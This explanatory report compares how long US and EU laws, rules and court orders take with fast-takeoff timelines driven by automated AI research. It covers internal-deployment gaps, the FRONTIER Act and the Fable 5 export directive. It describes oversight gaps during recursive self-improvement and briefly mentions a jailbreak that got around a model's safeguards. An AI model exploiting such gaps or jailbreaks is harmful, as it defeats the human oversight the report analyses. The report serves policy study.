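# Timescales of legislation and litigation compared with fast-takeoff timelines

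## The two timescales and the terms used to compare them

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which writers on regulation call the pacing problem. Artificial intelligence could produce an extreme case. Companies already use AI for much of the work of building new AI systems, and some researchers expect that once this work no longer needs people, years of progress could happen in months. Statutes and regulations often take years, and court orders take weeks or months. Even if a legislature acted quickly by its own standards, its law could therefore take effect after the events that mattered. The comparison here covers frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, and the law of the United States and the European Union.

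### How AI research could speed itself up

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include OpenAI and Anthropic staff, defines an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that compresses years of advances into months or less. The paper describes a loop in which AI systems get better at research tasks, so a developer that runs many copies of them has in effect a larger and faster research staff. That staff builds better systems, which the developer also puts to work on research, and the staff grows again.

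Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of about twenty million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas frontier companies now employ thousands. They divide the roughly ten trillion tokens (fragments of text) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the half a million or so that a model produces on a task that would take one researcher a working day. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's do.

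Ideas get harder to find, so twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster. Chan and colleagues write the growth of software quality A as dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of research labour, λ measures how much extra labour helps, and β measures how fast further improvements get harder. They assume that once AI does all the research, E rises in proportion to A, which makes the growth rate of A proportional to A^(λ−β). They call the ratio λ/β r. If r is above 1, each improvement brings the next one sooner and progress accelerates. Progress holds steady if r equals 1 and slows if r is below 1. Central estimates of r from past AI research are above 1, but their margins of error include values below 1.

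The equation leaves out several things that could slow the loop. Researchers need computing power for experiments and data for training, some tasks may resist automation, and some processes simply take time. A large training run can last three months or more, about as long as some legal procedures.

The software-only loop doesn't require new chips. A developer can use a better training method almost at once on machines it already owns, whereas a better chip design takes years of manufacturing and construction to add any computing power. The software-only loop therefore leaves the least time for legal procedure. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) also focus on software in *Takeoff Forecast* because it can improve faster than hardware. The loop still runs on a limited stock of chips, however, and if useful experiments have to grow as the largest training runs do, the supply of chips will limit its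 speed.

A fast takeoff is a passage from roughly human-level AI research to far superhuman AI within months to about two years. An intelligence explosion could begin but die out before completing a fast takeoff if r fell below 1. The pace multiplier is how many times faster AI progresses than it did before AI research was fully automated. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar measure: if one week of work with AI yields as much algorithmic progress as five weeks without any AI made after 2024, their multiplier is 5. Because AI already helps researchers, their figures are higher than a multiplier measured against the pace just before full automation. The multiplier can also be much lower than the speedup in the AI workers' coding. Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine a system that speeds up coding about a hundredfold but give it a multiplier of only about 5, because the project still has to wait for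 experiments and decide which to run next.

The multiplier converts legal time into technological time. At a multiplier of 10, a procedure that still takes six months spans five years' worth of AI progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) likens speeding up technology tenfold while people and institutions keep their schedules to leaving technology at its old speed and letting everyone stay awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

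### The stages of legal lag

Legal lag is the time from someone noticing a problem to an enforceable legal constraint on it. Officials have to notice the problem, draft a text and adopt it. The text then has to take effect, and someone has to enforce it. Courts may also review it, at no fixed point in the sequence. A challenger can often sue before anyone enforces the text, and a court can then put the constraint on hold with a stay, which is an order suspending a case, a judgment or the enforcement of a rule.

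The main US instruments pass through these stages as follows.

| Stage | Statute | Notice-and-comment rule | Executive order | Injunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Legislators | Agency | President and staff | A party with grounds to sue |
| Drafting | Bill and amendments | Proposed rule, with White House review if significant | White House text, often after agencies comment | Motion and evidence |
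| Adoption | Votes in the legislature, then usually a signature | Public comments, replies, final rule | President's signature | Judge's order |
| Effective date | Set by the text or by default rules | Normally at least 30 days after publication, 60 for major rules | At signing or on a stated date | Usually at once |
| Enforcement | Agencies, prosecutors or private suits | Agency, sometimes through courts | Agencies | Contempt of court |
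| Court review | Constitutional challenge, or preemption if it is a state law | Challenge to authority, reasoning or procedure | Challenge to the President's authority | Appeal |

A statute can bind a developer directly, or it can require an agency to write the rules, which takes additional time after the statute is enacted. Federal law can also displace a state statute, which is called preemption, so an act of Congress can undo years of work by a state legislature.

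Notice-and-comment rulemaking is the ordinary US procedure in which an agency proposes a rule, takes public comments and then issues it. The agency cannot begin without authority from Congress. The usual comment period is 30 days or more, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). Much of the work comes before and after this short period. According to *Rulemaking*, from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a White House office reviews significant rules both as proposals and in final form, and the agency has to answer every significant issue that commenters raise. An opponent with many lawyers can add to the agency's work by raising a large number of issues.

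An agency can act faster if it finds "good cause" to skip the proposal, for instance in a public health emergency. It can then issue an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency takes comments. The same finding can remove the waiting period before a major rule takes effect, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026). The agency still needs authority from Congress, and a court can still strike down the rule.

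An executive order skips most of the procedure. In a briefing on presidential transitions, the Congressional Research Service describes such orders as a direct path to set policy, with the force of law if they are valid. To be valid, an order must rest on the President's constitutional powers or on a power that Congress delegated, according to a Congressional Research Service summary that the research blog beSpacific reposted. In 1952 the Supreme Court struck down President Truman's order to seize the steel mills, as the National Constitution Center recounts in *Defining the President's Constitutional Powers to Issue Executive Orders*. A later President can also revoke an order, and orders tend to address government officials rather than private parties, as the Congressional Research Service notes in *Executive Orders*. An order aimed at a frontier developer may therefore impose no duty on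 the company until an agency acts.

An injunction requires no new legal text because the plaintiff relies on existing law. A preliminary injunction binds a party while a case is pending, and under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure a judge can grant it only after notice to the other side. A temporary restraining order, available within hours or days, holds matters in place until a hearing, and a judge can sometimes issue one without notice. The U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 65* limits an order issued without notice to 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the other side agrees to more time. Under Title VIII of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, an injunction binds only the parties, their agents and anyone acting in concert with them, so an order against one developer does not stop its competitors. Developers can also seek an injunction to block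 a rule.

### Two questions and one timeline

Debates about law and takeoff often involve two different questions. One is whether law can bind a developer before the takeoff is over. The other is whether a developer that delays the law for a year thereby gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals, including governments.

Delaying a law can decide the outcome in one company's favor only if the law could have stopped that company, the delay helps it more than its rivals, and the resulting lead is large enough to be decisive. If the law would have arrived too late anyway, a year's delay costs the developer money and doesn't change the outcome. If the law would have arrived in time but the delay frees every frontier developer equally, the public loses a year of protection and no developer gains a lead.

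A company can delay a law without corrupt or compliant officials by filing a lawsuit that it expects to lose. Regulatory capture is influence that makes public officials serve a regulated firm's interests over the public's, and it can change what a law requires as well as when it takes effect.

To illustrate the first question with invented numbers, suppose the takeoff starts at month 0 and lasts 12 months, and the legal lag is 18 months. Although the lag is longer than the takeoff, the legal response could still arrive before the takeoff ends, depending on when the lag began.

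| Legal clock starts | Law binds | Law binds after a further year's delay |
|---|---|---|
| 24 months before takeoff | 6 months before takeoff | Month 6 of takeoff |
| 12 months before takeoff | Month 6 of takeoff | 6 months after takeoff ends |
| When takeoff starts | 6 months after takeoff ends | 18 months after takeoff ends |

Suppose the clock starts at month s, counted from the start of the takeoff (negative if earlier), the lag is L months and the takeoff lasts T months. The law binds in time when s + L < T. A year's delay makes an otherwise timely law too late only when s + L falls within the last 12 months before T. With the numbers above, that means the clock started between 18 and 6 months before the takeoff. Outside that range the delay makes no difference, because the law is in time either way if the clock started earlier and too late either way if it started later.

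Even if a law that becomes binding in month 6 counts as "in time", it applies only to the second half of the takeoff. If the pace multiplier averaged 10 over the first six months, five years of progress at the old rate would have happened before the law was binding. Nobody will know in advance when the takeoff will start, either. One response is to adopt a conditional rule, whose duties begin when a stated event or measurement occurs. Officials can then draft and adopt the rule early, so that only detection, enforcement and any remaining litigation happen during the takeoff. Chan and colleagues argue for this kind of preparation because, they say, progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

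### Release and internal deployment

Detection may be the weak point, because a takeoff could happen before any release. The feedback loop requires only internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model inside the company, including for research, whether or not the company releases it. A company can run its best model on its own research for months without any customer seeing it. Anthropic reports, in figures that Chan and colleagues cite, that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from about 1% earlier in the year.

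Product law mostly imposes duties when a product reaches the market. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines how four frontier AI laws and bills treat models that never reach it. The clearest gap is in a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on non-compliant deployment does not cover a model that the developer uses only internally. The bill would let regulators demand code and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but they would first have to know which companies to ask.

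California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act go further by requiring large developers to assess the risk of catastrophe from internal use and to send regulators confidential summaries every quarter. Both also call for a review before a developer uses a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines "extensively". The summaries don't include the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no mechanism in either law for checking them independently.

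Whether the EU's AI Act covers models that a company uses only internally depends on how the Act is interpreted. It covers AI systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, including for the provider's own use, but it covers general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Pistillo, in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), examines two readings that could bring internal models under the Act. One treats a model as marketed once the company builds it into an internal system, and the other reads "placing on the market" to include use in the provider's own business. A recital, an explanatory clause in the Act's preamble, weighs against both readings because it excludes models that a company uses before marketing solely for research, development and prototyping. Kwon and Casper think that most internal models in operational use would fall under the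 Act by the first reading, and that speeding up commercial model development should not count as exempt scientific research. They may be right, but the boundaries are untested, and research and development is the use that would drive a takeoff. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is also cautious, stating that some existing frameworks "could in theory" extend to internal deployment.

Even a law that plainly covers internal use has to keep up with changes in internal models. A developer can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools without producing a new version for anyone to assess. At a pace multiplier of 10, the three months between quarterly summaries would bring as much progress as two and a half years at the old rate.

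## The view that law is too slow, and how long statutes and regulations take

People who doubt that law can bind a developer in time point first to earlier technologies. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that regulators face with any new technology. Early on, they could change its course easily, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with two colleagues, the legal scholar Gary Marchant argues that legislatures, agencies and courts are becoming slower to adapt even as technology speeds up, a mismatch known as the pacing problem.

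The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls a similar difficulty an "evidence dilemma". Officials may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave the public exposed if they wait for firm evidence. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse extend the worry to a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens in a decade.

People who write and lobby for AI laws also say that law is too slow for AI. Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator, told a panel, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI companies, said that AI "moves faster than any law can keep up with" (Fathom, 2026). He said this while welcoming a new federal bill, so he evidently still sees some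 point in legislating.

The pacing problem can support two claims. The stronger is that law is irrelevant to a fast takeoff, whatever legislators do and whenever they do it. The weaker is that a law that legislators start writing during the takeoff will take effect too late. Figures on how long laws take support only the weaker claim, because a legislature can start years ahead. Someone defending the stronger claim would also have to show that early laws fail, either because their drafters aimed at the wrong thing, as one would expect from Collingridge's dilemma, or because nobody can enforce them against a company whose technology changes so quickly.

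### How long federal agencies take to write a rule

In 2009 GAO, the congressional audit office, tried to measure how long agencies take to issue regulations and found that they kept little data on it. It therefore drew 16 rules at random from the major and other significant rules that selected agencies had completed between January 2006 and May 2008. Four rules came from each of the Department of Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The rules took just over four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly fourteen. The average was just over one year at the SEC, just over three at Transportation, five and a half at the EPA and seven at the FDA.

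GAO cautioned that the sample does not represent all agencies or all rules. The starting dates are the agencies' own best estimates, and officials said that staff had sometimes worked on an issue for years before the official start. The time from proposed rule to final rule is easier to date, and ranged from about half a year for an SEC rule on mutual fund data to nearly five years for an FDA rule on physician labeling. For most of the 16 rules, preparing the proposal took at least as long as the rest of the process. An agency that already had a finished proposal might therefore save half the time or more.

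A survey in *Regulation*, the magazine of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives a much shorter figure. It covered 361 major rules, those with an economic effect of $100 million or more, that 71 agencies and sub-agencies issued between 2005 and 2014. It measured the time from a rule's first appearance in the Unified Agenda, the government's public list of rules in preparation, to the publication of the final rule. The median was 401 days, and 46.3% of the rules took less than a year. The survey excluded time spent on lawsuits.

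*Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights* (2016), by the consumer group Public Citizen, used more than twenty years of data from the same agenda and found that economically significant rules, roughly the same class, took 2.4 years on average. The average was 3.4 years for rules finished in 2015 and 3.8 years for those finished in the first half of 2016.

| Study | Rules counted | Start of the clock | Result |
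|---|---|---|---|
| GAO | 16 major or other significant rules from four agencies | Agency's estimate of when it began work | Mean just over 4 years |
| Cato Institute | 361 major rules, 2005–2014 | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Median 401 days |
| Public Citizen | Economically significant rules over more than 20 years | First listing in the Unified Agenda | Mean 2.4 years |

GAO starts counting earliest, and its small sample leans toward health, safety and environmental rules. Cato and Public Citizen start counting from the same point, so the starting point can't explain why one figure is more than twice the other. Much of the gap is probably because one figure is a median and the other a mean. A few very slow rules raise a mean but barely change a median. In the Cato sample of 361 rules, six took more than ten years and another 34 took more than five. Those 40 rules account for at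 least seven and a half months of the sample's mean.

The median also depends on which rules are counted. It rises to 440 days without the 22 rules in the Cato sample that agencies issued without a proposal and before any listing in the agenda. The sample also includes rules from the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which typically needs just over a year, while the EPA's air office typically needs two and a half years. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) completed only four major rules in the period, and they took a decade on average.

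An annual average can rise without any agency slowing down if one of them finishes an old project. OSHA completed its rule on silica dust, which took more than 19 years, shortly before Public Citizen published its figures. Although Cato's authors think that agencies face too few obstacles and Public Citizen thinks they face too many, their numbers are compatible.

Even the 401-day median is slightly too long for an agency that starts work on the first day of a twelve-month takeoff. In a two-year takeoff, the agency would publish its rule with about eleven months left, and a major rule would usually take effect 60 days later, with about nine months left. Both cases assume that Congress has already given the agency the power to act and that no court suspends the rule. If AI progressed at ten times its earlier pace, it would make eleven years' worth of progress at the earlier pace in those 401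 days.

### Why a slow average may understate what agencies can do

How long an agency took to issue a rule is weak evidence of how long it needed. Officials told GAO that a rule can move faster if it is a management priority or has a statutory or court deadline, while staff set other rules aside. The years a rule takes can therefore include long stretches when nobody is working on it. GAO also found that a rule's complexity or size did not explain most of the variation in how long rules took, since some minor rules took as long as major ones.

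The Cato Institute survey gives an example of how priority can speed up rulemaking. Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act on financial regulation and the Affordable Care Act on health insurance in 2010. By the end of 2012, agencies had completed 26 major rules under Dodd-Frank and 35 under the Affordable Care Act. This is good evidence that a determined administration can issue many rules within about two years of a statute, but weaker evidence that it could do so during a six-month takeoff. Emergency statutes and interim final rules can shorten the process further.

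OSHA, by contrast, is slow because it expects strong resistance from industry and moves deliberately, according to the same survey. Frontier AI rules could be fast or slow. An intelligence explosion in progress would be an extraordinary reason to hurry, but the companies involved would have a lot of money at stake and good lawyers. Priority also depends on politics, so an administration can delay a rule it dislikes. According to Cato, rushing a rule also weakens the analysis behind it, which gives opponents more to attack in court.

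Nobody knows how much of the usual delay is avoidable. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* sorts the possible causes into technical difficulty, procedure and politics, and says there is no hard evidence on how much each contributes. It could estimate only the time spent on formal White House review, which was between 3% and 9% of the total for economically significant rules in the five years it checked. Abolishing that review would save weeks rather than years, although agencies may also spend time preparing for it. Public Citizen found that economically significant rules with an extra early round of public comment took 4.4 years, about twice as long as those without, but Legal Planet points out that agencies may add the round when a rule is already difficult.

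### From bill to duty in the European Union and the states

An agency that lacks authority has to wait for a statute. The European Union's AI Act is the usual example of a slow statute. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, it became law in 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The Commission's power to enforce those duties began in August 2026, more than five years after the proposal.

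American states have been quicker. The table shows the time from a bill's introduction to the date developers first had, or will have, to comply.

| Law | Introduced | Signed | Duties begin | Time from introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2026 | 51 months; 63 to enforcement |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
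| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |

Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office lists with the other two as a state frontier-safety statute.

California's twelve months for SB 53 would be longer or shorter if counted from a different starting point. The bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, had introduced an earlier bill, SB 1047, in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Counted from that introduction, California took 23 months. But Wiener added the main transparency duties to SB 53 only in July 2025, less than six months before they became binding. By then, much of the argument had already taken place over the vetoed bill.

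California's SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, among other things, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their safety policies and report incidents. A year may therefore be a fair estimate for a disclosure law in a willing state, but too optimistic for a law that restricts what a developer can build.

Europe's experience fits Collingridge's dilemma fairly well. The 2021 proposal had no separate set of duties for general-purpose models, and legislators added one during the negotiations as chatbots based on such models spread. If the EU had finished in two years, its law would probably have been aimed mainly at other uses of AI. But legislators changed the text before adopting it, and it now binds companies that had received little attention when the Commission began. SB 53 is also in force. These laws may constrain a takeoff only weakly, but their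 existence counts against the claim that law can only come afterwards.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, was a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released on June 4, 2026. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would have required large frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. It would also have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, while leaving laws on the use of AI in place.

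The preemption clause drew most of the opposition. Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that it would turn a floor under state protections into a federal ceiling. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against it within two weeks. Tech Policy Press's *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) reports that the co-chairs of a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue".

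The draft also covered too many subjects to move as one bill. It dealt with research funding, school curricula and job training as well as frontier models, and as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The sponsors split it up so that each part could go to a single committee (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on July 23. The House referred it that day to the Energy and Commerce Committee and, for some provisions, to the Science Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

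By mid-September, none of the package's bills had reached the House floor. Obernolte called it "a frustratingly slow process" and hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a recombined package in December. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, joined 106 colleagues in asking the Speaker to cancel a recess and vote on AI safeguards.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would set further deadlines after enactment. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days to issue minimum requirements for developers' frameworks, rules for licensing independent verification organizations, and criteria for deciding when a change to a model or framework is significant. Large frontier developers, defined as those with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over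 three years, would have to publish and follow a framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of first qualifying as large if that is later. Even if Congress had passed the bill the day it was introduced, the frameworks would not have been due until July 23, 2027.

The 180-day limit is ambitious. The bill requires ordinary rulemaking procedure, and according to GAO, the White House office that reviews significant rules generally has up to 90 days for each review. Two full-length reviews, one of the proposal and one of the final rule, would take all 180 days. The fastest rule in GAO's sample took about half a year just to go from proposal to final text, and it came from the SEC, whose rules don't go through White House review. A statutory deadline may help, but a new office would have to complete three rulemakings at once to meet it. Developers' own deadline runs from enactment,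 not from when the rules are finished, which limits the damage if the office is late.

Software progress could also weaken the bill's coverage. The bill defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later training. The Under Secretary could raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. In a takeoff driven by better algorithms, developers could reach a given capability with less and less computing power, so a dangerous model might fall below the threshold. Congress would then have to amend the statute to cover it.

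Other parts of the bill could operate quickly once it was law. If a developer's work on a frontier model presented an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the developer to suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would take effect as soon as the government served it on the company. It would lapse after 45 days at most, and the Secretary could replace it with a final order lasting 90 days, renewable on fresh findings. No federal official, including the President, could use any other power, such as another emergency statute, to restrict a frontier model on that ground.

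The sponsors had meanwhile changed the preemption clause. The July bill prevents states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits, or incident reporting, and it has no three-year limit. When Fiefia criticized the FRONTIER Act's three-year preemption at the December panel that Keith covered, he was describing a feature of the June draft. A three-year limit would be less harsh on the states than the open-ended clause, although three years is longer than any fast takeoff as defined here.

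The July version could also free developers from some state duties months before the federal replacements began. Its preemption section sets no later starting date of its own, while developers would have a year to produce their federal frameworks. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

The bill's prospects changed again when Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. On November 19, Trahan released an outline of a rewrite. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) describes the rewrite's central change as "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. Trahan had not released the full text by the end of the month.

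*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also widen the duty to report incidents. If AI does most of the work of building a developer's next models, which the report calls recursive self-improvement, the developer would have to disclose this and submit to audits. The bill would then directly cover the process behind a fast takeoff. A separate August proposal, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, would have a federal testing center track how well AI systems do AI research. Developers' participation would remain voluntary, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI*.

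As of December 1, Obernolte had not agreed to Trahan's changes, and Politico reported that she might go ahead without him. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so unless the current one passes the FRONTIER Act by early January, its supporters will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' majorities, at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are smaller than the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

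A fairly optimistic assumption is that the next Congress enacts a version on July 1, 2027, and keeps the one-year deadline. Large developers would then owe their first federal frameworks on July 1, 2028, almost 25 months after the sponsors released their draft. A two-year takeoff that began on the day of the draft would be over by then. The emergency power would have been available for roughly the last year of that takeoff, which may matter more than the frameworks.

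### Bills that never become law

All these durations are based on completed laws and rules or, in the federal case, on an assumption that Congress will pass a law. The three rulemaking studies leave out rules that agencies abandoned. The averages therefore measure how long a law or rule takes if it is completed. Estimating whether a law will be binding in time also requires the probability that it passes.

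State AI bills appear to have a low chance of passing. Broadband Breakfast reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, counted 1,134 introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. This ratio somewhat exaggerates the difficulty of passing a law, because legislators often introduce several bills on the same subject and need only one of them to pass. Few of the 1,134 bills concerned catastrophic risk, and the ratio does not indicate how a legislature would behave in an obvious emergency.

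Fiefia's HB 286 in Utah, a closer comparison, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. It cleared a House committee without dissent. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate. Slow procedure had little to do with its failure, since the letter would presumably have had the same effect if the legislature had worked twice as fast.

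Enacting a law doesn't guarantee that its duties will take effect either. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed its effective date, and replaced it in May 2026 before its main requirements had begun, so there is no time from introduction to enforceable duty to measure for the original law. The privacy group EPIC says the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

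A failed bill can still be useful. After SB 1047 failed, California's legislators reused its argument, though not its text. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his bill in 2027, but Utah's legislature holds only one regular session a year, which begins in January and lasts 45 days. If the bill fails again, its next chance in a regular session comes in January 2028, and a twelve-month takeoff could fit almost entirely between the two sessions.

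## The view that governments can act within days

The time it takes to make ordinary laws and rules mostly reflects how officials act when they have no pressing reason to hurry. In an emergency, officials can use powers that Congress delegated years earlier, which may require only a signature, and they can skip steps in the procedures that still apply. People who think law can keep up with a fast takeoff therefore argue that the relevant delay is how long frightened officials take to act, which may be days or weeks.

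The argument is most persuasive when the government wants a company to stop doing something. A developer may need months to set up a testing program that complies with a new rule, but it can switch off a model in hours. Anthropic did so on government orders in June 2026.

### The Fable 5 directive

Anthropic released two models on Tuesday, June 9, 2026. Claude Fable 5 was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, and went to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter barred every foreign national from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its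 users' nationality, so it disabled the models for all customers that night. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that a US official had confirmed the letter.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a license for certain exports. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that such letters take effect immediately, without notice-and-comment rulemaking, and that Commerce had already used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the letter and reported that the license requirement runs "until further notice" and that Lutnick threatens criminal and civil penalties. Business Standard carried the report as *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

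The letter cited two legal grounds, according to *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A section of the Export Administration Regulations lets it require a license where an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. The order applied to Anthropic's staff because export law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

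Both grounds were open to dispute. Commerce had never treated access to a model as an export, and it had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power. According to Mondaq, a worldwide requirement covering every foreign person was also unprecedented. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to have the directive set aside.

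Anthropic still complied within hours. A company facing criminal penalties will often obey a legally doubtful order until a court rules on it, so the government may be able to stop a developer quickly even with weak legal authority.

Anthropic objected that the letter didn't specify the security concern and that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said the technique was to ask Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company argued that this did not justify recalling a product with hundreds of millions of users, and that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with a transparent and fair process.

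Officials gave a different account. White House adviser David Sacks wrote that they had acted "reluctantly" after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "refused" to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model (Reuters, in The Standard's *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says*). A single unnamed source told Semafor that officials also suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos (*White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*). Anthropic says nobody raised this with it (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*).

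Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday, June 15, and the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. On June 26 Lutnick allowed selected organizations to use Mythos 5 again. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day.

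Lutnick attached conditions to lifting the restrictions. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the restrictions. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at the government's request. No similar letter to OpenAI is publicly known, but the company had just seen the government restrict a competitor that refused.

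### The effect on research inside Anthropic

The order's relevance to a takeoff depends mainly on whether it slowed Anthropic's research. The passage Bloomberg quotes requires a license to give foreign persons access to two models. It does not forbid training, or use of the models by employees who are US citizens or permanent residents. Anthropic's two statements on the episode leave open whether those employees kept using the models for research.

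Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* reports that foreign employees did lose access. Jimmy Goodrich, a specialist in technology policy at the University of California, told Reuters that the order banned Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research and development. That probably overstates the order's effect, since they could still use Anthropic's older models. Even so, the foreign employees who lost access could have been a large share of the research staff. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. The share without citizenship or permanent residence must be smaller, and no figure for Anthropic is public.

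Rozenshtein points out that a control on employees could keep out some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government. Lutnick's letter of June 26 exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. Because the two models are the same underneath, the exemption removed most of the direct obstacle to research after two weeks.

Semafor's *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* argued that applying the same rule to every laboratory might make frontier development illegal, because so many foreigners work on it. Today that would give the government strong but crude control over research. It would have less control during a takeoff, when AI systems would do most of the work. A developer could run its models on American servers, supervised by American staff, without exporting anything, so a government that wanted to stop the research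 would need another legal power.

### Rules issued without prior comment

An "is informed" letter binds only the company that receives it. To bind every developer, an agency usually has to issue a rule, and it can skip the proposal stage if it finds good cause. GAO found that agencies issued 128 major rules without a prior proposal between January 20, 2013, and January 20, 2025, about 11% of all major rules in that period. Of these, 116 were interim final rules and 12 were direct final rules, which are meant for uncontroversial matters and must be withdrawn if the agency receives adverse comments.

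Agencies cited good cause for 82 of the 116 interim final rules, or 71%. Most of the others relied on a different exemption, such as the one for military and foreign affairs, or on a statute that waived the requirement. In ordinary years, agencies issued two to ten major rules without a proposal. During the pandemic, they issued 55 such rules in response to COVID-19 alone, citing good cause for 41.

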